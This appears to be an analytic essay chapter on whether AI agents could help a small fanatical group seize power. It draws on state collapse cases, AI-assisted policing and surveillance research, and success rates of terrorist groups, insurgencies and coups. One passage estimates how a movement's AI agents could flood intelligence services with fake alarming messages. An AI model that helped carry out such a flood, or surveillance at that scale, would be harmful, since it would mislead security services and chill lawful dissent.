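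Cyberattacks have so far been a weak way to bring down a government. In 2022 the criminal gang Conti crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, then announced that it wanted to overthrow the government. The new president declared a national emergency, and the state had trouble paying its teachers, but the government survived and Conti soon broke up. AI has become much better at hacking since then, so this case is less reassuring than it was. An attack that stopped soldiers' pay for months could do real harm to a government already short of loyal troops, though someone else would still have to be in a position to take over.

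Disinformation is moderately effective against a failing state but weak against a healthy one. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, he quickly denied it, and the army fought on. The Taliban's story about a secret deal worked without AI on soldiers whose government had stopped answering their calls for help. Better fakes would make such stories more convincing, but the soldiers' situation probably matters more.

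**The argument from job loss is weak.** Mass unemployment caused by AI could anger many people, and a state that relies on taxing wages could run short of money just as more people needed its help. This is the most plausible way for AI to cause the kind of crisis Skocpol described. But AI may also make a country richer and give its government more to tax. Goldstone's team found that political institutions predicted instability better than economic conditions did, and angry unemployed people might join any movement, or none.

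### Sturdier states

Governments can use AI too, and it could have reduced some of the problems of the governments that fell. Software that compared payrolls with phone records, food deliveries and photographs from the outposts might have shown Ghani much earlier that some of the soldiers on his payroll did not exist. AI agents could also have planned supply flights and warned of shortages. Police surveillance may become an even bigger advantage for governments.

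Afghanistan already had a computerised payroll, with fingerprints or similar data for about 97 per cent of its personnel, but ghost personnel remained on it. SIGAR found that nobody reliably checked who turned up for duty, and that some officials responsible for the data profited from the fraud. Ghani also sidelined competent generals because he feared a coup. A ruler with that fear could easily ignore an accurate warning from an AI system.

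Robot soldiers would change much more than better accounts. They don't need wages, take calls from village elders or panic when the police leave, so a state with enough of them might survive the loss of nearly all its human support, provided it could maintain them. The Afghan air force was the republic's greatest advantage over the Taliban, and it began to fail within weeks of losing its foreign mechanics. A poor country that rented its robots and AI models from abroad could lose its whole army if a foreign government or company withdrew them.

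### Counting the cases

The table shows which of the movements described so far, along with Castro's and Guevara's, faced a state that had broken down and could no longer rely on its own forces.

| Movement | Had the state broken down? | Did it take over the national government? |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks, 1917 | Yes | Yes |
| Castro in Cuba, 1959 | Yes | Yes |
| Khomeini's supporters, 1979 | Yes, largely because of the revolt itself | Yes |
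| Taliban, 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| HTS, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Islamic State, 2014–19 | In parts of Iraq and Syria | No; it took territory and lost it |
| Boko Haram, since 2009 | In parts of the north-east | No |
| Guevara in Bolivia, 1967 | No | No |
| Provisional IRA | No | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | No | No |

All five movements that won power took over a state that had broken down. A breakdown therefore looks necessary for a movement that seizes power from outside the government, though ten well-known cases are a small and uneven sample. A movement that wins an election, as Aum tried to, doesn't need the state to break down.

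The result is also partly true by definition, since a government that loses its capital to rebels could not rely on its army at the time. The order of events is more informative. In Russia, the tsar's army was failing before the Bolsheviks had much influence. In Afghanistan and Syria, foreign allies' decisions and troubles caused much of the collapse. The movement itself was the main cause only in Iran and, to some extent, in Cuba, and the Iranian movement needed millions of people.

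State collapse is not enough to put a movement in power and keep it there. Every party in Russia faced the same collapse in 1917, and the Bolsheviks took power even though the Socialist Revolutionaries had far more voters. Iran's National Front had the same opportunity as Khomeini but could not bring large crowds into the streets. The Islamic State took Mosul after the Iraqi army fled, but stronger armies later drove it out.

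The winners all had large numbers of people ready when the government fell. Castro's force was the smallest, and it had grown from about 20 men to perhaps a few thousand by the time Batista fled. If a government fell now, fifty people with 10,000 AI agents could draft a constitution, a budget and a radio address within hours, but any colonel with a loyal battalion could reach the ministries before them.

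## Police and intelligence services with AI

Most movements have to deal with the police long before any army stops fighting. The police can use the same AI models as the movement, and they also have search warrants, informants and prisons, so AI may help them more. So far, there is decent evidence that it helps them find and identify people, but very little that it helps them win anyone's trust.

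### Overwatch

In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired revealed Overwatch, a product that the New York company Massive Blue sells to American police departments. The software scans social media and other public parts of the internet for possible suspects, then talks to them through invented characters, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. These characters have their own accounts and AI-generated profile pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025).

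One character, Jason, is a shy 14-year-old whose parents came from Ecuador. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who speaks Yemeni Arabic and can chat on Signal. Heidi is a lonely, divorced activist from San Francisco. The sales material also offered characters who were escorts, money launderers and college protesters, so the company was selling a way to befriend activists as well as traffickers.

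Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas and round-the-clock monitoring, according to the opinion site Liberty Nation. That is $7,200 per persona if all 50 are used. A state grant to fight human trafficking paid for the contract. Criminal Legal News puts the cost higher, at nearly half a million dollars.

After six months with Overwatch, the county had made no arrests using it, though the sheriff's office said it was following a lead in an arson case. By May 2025 the reporters had found no arrests anywhere that resulted from the software. Massive Blue refused to say how many arrests it had led to, and when a county supervisor asked how the product worked, the chief deputy called the details "essentially trade secrets".

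Six months is a short time for undercover work, and police sometimes conceal which tool produced a lead. But a company with successes to report would have had good commercial reasons to mention one.

Companies have continued to sell AI personas to police despite bad publicity. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reported that one company was offering them to departments across the United States in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of an affidavit, reported that police in Livonia, Michigan, arrested a man in October who had arranged to meet a supposed 15-year-old boy. The boy's photo was AI-generated, but a human officer wrote all the messages. Police used the facial recognition service Clearview AI to help identify the man, and Flock, a network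 of cameras that read number plates, to track him.

In Livonia, AI supplied a face and helped with a search, while a person did the work that required trust. The division of labour in recruitment is much the same.

### Cameras in China

China offers better evidence because many local governments bought similar technology at different times. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts in which police and other security bodies bought from companies that make facial recognition AI.

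They first tested whether unrest led to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, security purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts per quarter. Most of the increase came after the unrest.

Something else, such as an economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather but has no obvious direct effect on what software the police order. When they looked only at unrest that the weather helped to explain, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases was almost twice as large.

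They then tested whether the technology worked, and found that weather that normally leads to unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures where the security services had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just because richer or better-run places are calmer. Chinese security agencies also used the technology in place of some police. Those that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

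Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their measure of unrest includes public demands and threats such as boycotts, and only about a quarter of the events were protests. It would not include a secret cell that never demonstrates.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu (2020) considers how a dictator uses better information. A ruler who can't tell loyal citizens from secret opponents has to keep everybody reasonably content. Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 might lead an uprising. Giving every resident a benefit worth $100 costs $100,000. If surveillance can identify the ten, and watching and jailing each one costs $2,000, repression costs $20,000, and the ruler may cut the benefits.

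Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that received digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that did not receive them at the same time. Surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, and reduced the provision of public goods. Like any such comparison, this one is reliable only if the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

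Both studies use data from before the current generation of AI models. Newer research suggests that the kind of surveillance matters. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, distinguishes visible cameras, which make people more careful when they think someone is watching, from facial recognition, which lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more compliant in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk.

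A small vanguard is especially vulnerable to arrests because nearly all its members are organisers. If the police identify and arrest ten people, a party of 50,000 is barely affected, but a group of fifty loses a fifth of its members, including the people who knew how to supervise a fifth of its AI agents.

### Reading everything

Governments have long collected more information than they could read. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a larger number of part-time informants in a country of about 16 million people.

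By a rough calculation, even a poor government could afford to have AI read every short message its people send. If each person in a country of ten million sends 50 a day, there are 500 million messages to read. At five seconds each, that would take about 87,000 people working eight-hour days, nearly the Stasi's entire staff. If a message averages 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the total is ten billion tokens. Some small commercial models cost about ten cents per million tokens in 2025, so a first reading would cost around $1,000 a day. Including the instructions and the model's written answers might make the true cost ten times higher.

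The government would still have to get hold of the messages, which is difficult with encrypted apps, but police powers and hacking help a great deal. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. Europol, the EU's police agency, later counted about 115 million conversations, over 60,000 users and 6,558 arrests. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had trained software to pick out messages that threatened someone's life, so officers could read those first. A movement could not get a court's approval to collect its opponents' private messages on that scale.

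Intelligence services often fail even when they have read the right document. According to the New York Times, Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 more than a year in advance. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan, a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. AI might have sent the warning sooner and to more people, but the officers would still have had to believe it.

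The Stasi's own end is an even clearer example. In June 1989 it estimated that the country's opposition groups had about 2,500 active members, some 60 of whom formed the hard core. Within months hundreds of thousands of people were marching, and even with perfect files on those 60, the Stasi would not have known what to do about the rest of the population. The leaders did not order a massacre, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the Berlin Wall opened.

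The state's advantage in models and computing power can also depend on private companies, which can refuse to serve a government as well as a movement. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A rich state that loses a provider can move its data elsewhere or build its own system.

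### What favours the movement

After the Provisional IRA nearly killed Margaret Thatcher at a Brighton hotel in 1984, it told the British government that "we only have to be lucky once". The police have to stop every plot, which is an advantage for a group planning an attack but much less of one for a group that wants to govern. The People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group led by a few dozen people, failed several times before it killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881. No uprising followed. His son took the throne and strengthened the political police, and the monarchy lasted another 36 years.

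Movements may adopt new tools faster than police because they don't have to follow procurement rules or hold public hearings. ISWAP in Nigeria had AI units by about 2024, but Pinal County was already trying out AI personas that year, so the police were not far behind. The county's purchase had not been shown to work, whereas ISWAP's commanders believed they were getting useful answers.

Official statements from 2025 show that security services take terrorists' use of AI seriously, but not whether the services or the terrorists benefit more from it. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in October that terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets. He also said that MI5 and the police had stopped 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020. In its 2025 terrorism report, Europol counted 58 completed, failed or foiled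 attacks and 449 arrests in the EU in 2024, and described AI mainly as a propaganda tool. These figures don't show how many plots AI helped to detect or plan.

Movements also have the advantage of being able to ignore the law. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, noted in his July 2025 report that it is hard to hold anyone liable for what a terrorist chatbot says. He suggested that the government consider a new offence of making or possessing a program designed to stir up hatred. Until such a law exists, the police may have to watch someone build the chatbot and wait for a different crime. But the police sometimes find ways round the legal limits on their own work. The Marshall Project (2025) describes a system that tracks people without using their faces or other biometric data, and so escapes most laws on identification technology.

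The movement's best new option is probably to flood police and intelligence services with false leads. Suppose a service's AI system reads 500 million messages a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. That produces 5,000 false alarms a day, and if each takes half an hour to check, the service needs a little over 300 people to check them. A movement's AI agents could easily write another 5,000 alarming messages each day. The service would then have to double that staff, raise its threshold for flagging messages or let software dismiss some of the alarms.

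Even crude floods of false threats cause a lot of disruption. In May 2024 somebody emailed bomb threats to more than a thousand Slovak schools. Police had to treat the threats as real, and many schools closed, but nobody found a bomb. The disruption was brief, though, and police can learn to group messages that come from similar accounts or use similar wording. A flood also alerts police that somebody is behind it, which is a problem for a group of fifty people who want to stay unnoticed. The tactic makes more sense as cover for a single day's operation than as a permanent defence.

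### Strong, weak and friendly services

In a strong state such as China, the same government controls the cameras, the phone companies and the police. AI probably gives the state a large advantage there, at least against organisers it can identify. A movement's AI agents can write any number of leaflets, but its human members still have homes and phones that the state can monitor.

A weak state can buy much of the same equipment. Beraja and colleagues found that winning a security contract after local unrest roughly tripled the chance that a Chinese AI firm would start exporting. But the equipment needs electricity, maintenance and people to act on its alerts. Nigeria borrowed from China to build a $470 million police communications network that included about 2,000 cameras in Abuja and Lagos, and most of the cameras reportedly stopped working. In the north-east, where ISWAP and its rival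 fight, the factions can place spies in villages that the police rarely visit. AI may well help the movement more than the state in such places, because the movement can use a chatbot with a laptop and a satellite connection, while a state surveillance system needs thousands of working parts.

A police service that likes a movement may protect it instead of suppressing it. In the early 1920s Wilhelm Frick ran the political police in Munich. At the trial after Hitler's failed 1923 coup, he testified that the police had deliberately protected the young Nazi Party when they could easily have crushed it. Hitler later made him interior minister. Better surveillance would not have harmed the Nazis in Munich, and Frick could have used it against their rivals.

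A single sympathiser can also be enough to compromise a service. Nikolai Kletochnikov got a job as a clerk in the tsar's secret police in 1879 and passed the names of its informants to the People's Will for almost two years. Malinovsky later did the reverse, informing on the Bolsheviks to the police. AI would reduce the number of clerks, giving a movement fewer chances to place one. But each remaining official could probably search far more of the service's files, just as each of the fifty can open more of the movement's. A service that replaces its staff with AI also loses some of the people who might object if their director started working for a sect.

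### The cost to ordinary opposition

Tools that look for vanguards inevitably examine many people who have done nothing illegal. Overwatch's protester personas are one example. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document that shows police scanning social media for posts against AI data centres. Opposing a data centre is ordinary local politics, and the US Constitution protects it.

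Koebler (2026) reports in *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* that police intelligence centres warned officers about online discussion of how to destroy Flock's number-plate cameras. Destroying a camera is a crime, so the police have a legitimate reason to monitor this discussion. But people who merely dislike the cameras use the same hashtags and follow the same accounts, so a system that searches by subject will collect their posts too.

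The targets extend beyond local campaigners. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. *Stop the Chill* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that US agencies have increasingly used AI tools to monitor protesters, students and journalists. The organisation is an advocacy group, but individual cases give its claim some support.

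Mistakes are hard to correct when the system is secret. Matthew Guariglia of the EFF, an American digital rights group, told a congressional subcommittee that secrecy prevents the public and lawmakers from learning when generative AI gets things wrong. A student whose visa application fails may never discover that a model misread a joke they posted. Even if the software makes no mistakes, people who know it reads their posts may say less, which is roughly the everyday compliance Chen and Zhan describe in China.

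When reading people's posts was expensive, the police needed a reason to choose one person over another. At $1,000 a day for a whole country, they don't, so only the law can now limit whom they monitor. Defenders of such monitoring can fairly reply that the police can't know who is dangerous until they look. They can also fairly say that a human reading a public post is no less intrusive than a machine, but this doesn't account for the limit that cost used to impose.

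Governments also have a selfish reason to be careful with software that searches public posts. It will mostly find people who write under their own names, and they are usually the least likely to be planning a coup. The shah had silenced most of his open opponents, so the liberal parties that some Iranians might have joined in 1978 were much weaker.

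## How often radical groups reach their aims

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, studied 268 terrorist groups that had stopped by 2006 and whose members had mostly given up terrorism. Of these, 27, or 10 per cent, stopped because they got what they wanted. Another 114 moved into ordinary politics. Police and intelligence services ended 107 through arrests and killings, and military force ended 20.

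The movements in the earlier chapters did much better than that. Of the ten in the table on state breakdown, five took over a national government. But those ten are famous, and winning is one of the main ways to become famous. Suppose that five of every hundred groups win and all five become famous, along with five of the 95 losers that did something memorable, such as Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. Half of the famous groups would then be winners, although only 5 per cent of all groups won.

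Several researchers have tried to count the obscure groups too. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) compares what terrorist groups achieved with their stated aims. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin used a much longer list in her 2009 book *How Terrorism Ends*, which The National reviewed under the same title. *Do Terrorists Win?* (Fortna, 2015) compares rebels who used terrorism with rebels who did not. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) covers larger rebellions, and *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) collects attempted coups.

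| Study | What it counts | Period | What success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahms | 42 aims of the 28 groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations | Groups listed since 2001 | Achieving a stated aim, at least in large part | 3 of 42 (7%) |
| Cronin | 457 terrorist organisations | Active since 1968 | Achieving the group's goals | About 5% |
| Jones and Libicki | 268 terrorist groups that ended | 1968–2006 | Stopping because the goals were met | 27 of 268 (10%) |
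| Fortna | 104 rebel groups in civil wars | 1989–2004 | Winning, or reaching a settlement | Less likely for groups that used terrorism |
| RAND | 89 insurgencies | Since 1945 | Defeating the government | 26 of 54 decided cases (48%) |
| Powell and Thyne | 457 coup attempts | 1950–2010 | Holding power for seven days | 227 of 457 (50%) |

(Cronin's list and the list of coups have the same length by coincidence.)

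### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the difference comes from which groups are counted. Jones and Libicki started with 648 groups but left out 244 that were still active and 136 that had splintered and whose members went on fighting under other names. If the splintered groups count as failures, the 27 victories are 7 per cent of the groups that ended. As a share of all 648, they are 4 per cent, which is close to Cronin's figure. The 4 per cent figure may be slightly low, because some of the active groups could still win. The Taliban, for example, were fighting in 2006 and took Kabul in 2021.

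The size of the groups matters even more. Nearly two thirds of the terrorist groups had fewer than 100 members, whereas a rebellion has to be fairly large to be called an insurgency. Jones and Libicki require more than 1,000 deaths, with more than 100 on each side, which would exclude Guevara's campaign in Bolivia. A list of insurgencies therefore leaves out most of the bands that failed early, so its success rate is higher than that of rebels in general. The 48 per cent in the table also excludes 19 insurgencies with mixed results and 16 that were still going on. Insurgents had clearly won 29 per cent of all 89.

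The studies also use different definitions of success. Middle East Forum's *Does terrorism work, meaning, does it achieve its perpetrators' objectives?* lists Abrahms's three successes. Hezbollah drove foreign peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and later Israeli troops, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka, which they lost again in 2009. Neither group took over a national government. In a later study of 124 campaigns by militant groups, Abrahms counted a campaign as successful if a government gave in even partly to a single demand. By that generous standard, 37 campaigns (30 per cent) succeeded.

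For a group of fifty that wants to run a country, a 5 per cent success rate is probably too high. The terrorism studies include many groups that wanted something much smaller, such as a change in one policy. Some of the 27 successful groups also contributed nothing to their success. A few Armenian groups, for example, disbanded because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Armenia had become independent. The lists also depend on media reports of violence, so they miss any group that broke up before it did anything newsworthy. But they also leave out movements that never used terrorism, including the mass nonviolent campaigns that have done much better.

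### Coups start inside the state

Coups succeed about ten times as often as the terrorist groups Cronin studied, mainly because the plotters already control part of the state. Powell and Thyne count as coups only illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. They excluded 153 events from older lists because those events were rebel fighting. In El Salvador in 1981, for example, guerrillas called on the army to defect, but no part of the government helped them.

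Even someone in high office needs soldiers to carry out a coup. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted one in 1962 and failed because he could not get enough of the army behind him. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, with high-ranking officers the largest group of leaders, and that civilians led only a small number.

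The counting rules make coups look somewhat easier than they are. Plotters who lose their nerve or are arrested before they act do not appear in the data, while a terrorist group is listed as soon as it shows signs of existing. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* does include plots, and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Even the lower figure is far above the rate for terrorist groups, so the counting rules explain only a small part of the gap.

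The success rate of coups has hardly changed since 2010. A later version of Powell and Thyne's data lists 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and a failed one in Benin, all within eight weeks. Powell and Thyne added another attempt, in Niger, in August 2026 and have announced substantial revisions, so the totals will change.

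A coup plotter with a 50 per cent chance of success has odds of 1 to 1, while an outside group with a 5 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 19. AI would therefore have to multiply the outside group's odds by 19 to match the coup plotter's. This comparison exaggerates the value of having insiders, because officers usually wait until they think they can win, but the gap is very wide.

### What the winners had

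Size is the best predictor of outcomes in Jones and Libicki's data. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than 25 per cent of the time, and groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. A group's peak size alone explained 32 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Adding ideology, goals, national income and political freedom raised this only to 34 per cent. However, just 30 of the 648 groups ever had more than 10,000 members, so the 25 per cent figure is based on few cases.

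Limited aims also seem to help. No group that wanted a social revolution or an empire of several countries won in the period studied. This suggests poor odds for vanguards, which by definition want to remake a society.

Jones and Libicki also found that no religious group had ended in victory, but this result has held up less well. Of the 45 religious groups that had ended, 26 had splintered, which leaves only 19 to judge by. If such groups won 10 per cent of the time, like the rest, the chance of seeing no victories among 19 would still be about one in seven. Since then the Taliban have taken Afghanistan and HTS has taken Syria. Both cases still fit the finding about limited aims. The Taliban wanted one country, and HTS had left al-Qaeda, whose ambitions go well beyond Syria, eight years before it won. The Islamic State, which made far wider claims, lost its territory.

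Groups that attack civilians are more likely to lose. Abrahms found that groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed, and wrote on openDemocracy that the only groups to reach their goals had mainly attacked military targets. RAND and Fortna found much the same in larger conflicts. Fortna also found that rebels who used terrorism fought longer wars, so terrorism may have helped them survive without helping them win. The cause is uncertain, because a group that is already losing may turn to attacking civilians. Still, the lone attackers whom a chatbot might encourage would probably choose civilians, which is another reason they would be of little use to a movement that wants to govern.

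Foreign support may matter most. According to RAND, in conflicts that ended in a clear win or defeat, insurgents with a state sponsor had two wins for every defeat, while those that lost their sponsor had one win for every four defeats. Part of this eightfold difference in odds may arise because sponsors abandon groups they expect to lose.

### Does size matter because of the labour?

The fifty people with 10,000 AI agents might argue that they should now count as a large group. If members mattered only for the work they do, and agents could do all of it, the group's chance of winning would rise from almost nothing to perhaps 25 per cent, which is about the most favourable estimate the data can support.

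Size probably matters for other reasons too. A group with 10,000 members has people who can fight, and friends and relatives who may hide them. Whatever let it grow that big, such as a popular cause or a government too weak to stop it recruiting, may also explain why it won. Jones and Libicki add that groups that last longer may be bigger because they have had more time to recruit. Acquiring 10,000 AI agents would not make the cause popular or the government weak.

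Insurgencies that RAND classed as weak won 50 per cent of their decided cases, about the same as insurgencies in general. This is partial evidence that a movement's own capacity for work does not decide the outcome. Weak insurgencies could win when the government was also weak or incompetent, or when their cause was strong enough. Aum's ten thousand followers were also not enough to win it a single seat.

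RAND found that insurgents with a single, traditional hierarchy did better than loose networks, which is one reason to think AI agents could help a radical group succeed. Fifty people directing obedient agents could be more unified than any human organisation of that size. But they would lose the benefit the Bolsheviks got from a Central Committee that ignored Lenin's bad ideas, so it is unclear how much the extra unity would help.

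### Better attempts or more attempts?

Suppose that a group's chance of winning is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If AI doubled the odds to 2 to 19, the chance would be about 9.5 per cent. If AI helped the police and the army more than the group, and halved the odds to 1 to 38, the chance would be about 2.6 per cent. Nobody has measured the effect, so both changes are guesses. (The calculation uses odds because doubling a coup plotter's 50 per cent chance directly would make success certain.)

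Either way, most groups would still fail. But AI may also increase the number of groups that try, since starting one would take fewer people. The table shows how many groups would reach their aims on average.

| Groups that try | AI halves the odds | No change | AI doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

A hundred groups whose odds AI has halved would produce more winners than twenty groups whose odds it has doubled. The chance that at least one of the hundred wins is about 93 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for twenty groups without AI. So AI could lower every movement's odds of success and still make it more likely that a fanatical movement takes power somewhere.

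The first of two good objections to this is that the extra groups would be less likely to succeed than the old ones. Many would consist of a handful of people and a website. If AI made 80 new groups possible, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching its aims, they would add only 0.4 successes on average.

The other, more serious objection is that all five of the earlier movements that won did so when a state had broken down, and the number of such breakdowns does not depend much on how many small groups are waiting for one. If three governments collapse in a decade, a hundred groups cannot take over more than three countries, and a local army or a rival party will often take power first. More attempts would then mainly change which group wins, though they could still do a lot of harm, as Aum's did.

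### Could AI make the old rates useless?

None of the groups in these studies had AI agents for staff, so their success rates are only a starting point for estimating how groups that do will fare. There is a reasonable argument that these rates will soon be a poor guide. Small groups have failed under conditions in which every extra hour of work required another person, whom someone had to recruit and who might become a police informant. AI agents may remove that constraint. The argument becomes much stronger if robots can replace soldiers.

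The falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns in the age of social media suggests that easier organising has not so far helped groups reach their aims more often. But the comparison with AI is not very close, because social media only helped people find each other, while AI agents can do some of the work themselves.

Detecting a change in the success rate would take far too long. Distinguishing a 9.5 per cent rate from a 5 per cent rate with reasonable confidence would require data on roughly 200 finished groups. Jones and Libicki's 268 groups ended over 39 years, or about seven a year, and at that pace it would take almost thirty years for 200 more to end.

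Other evidence could appear much sooner. The clearest would be a group of fewer than a hundred people doing something only large groups have managed, such as holding a town for a year or keeping a major industry on strike. A series of successful coups by civilians without support from military officers would be even more striking.

How small groups end is also worth watching. If they survive for many years in countries with competent police, AI is probably helping them hide or operate with fewer people who might inform on them. If the police catch them sooner even as they use more AI agents, AI is probably helping the state more than the groups, and 5 per cent will have been too high.
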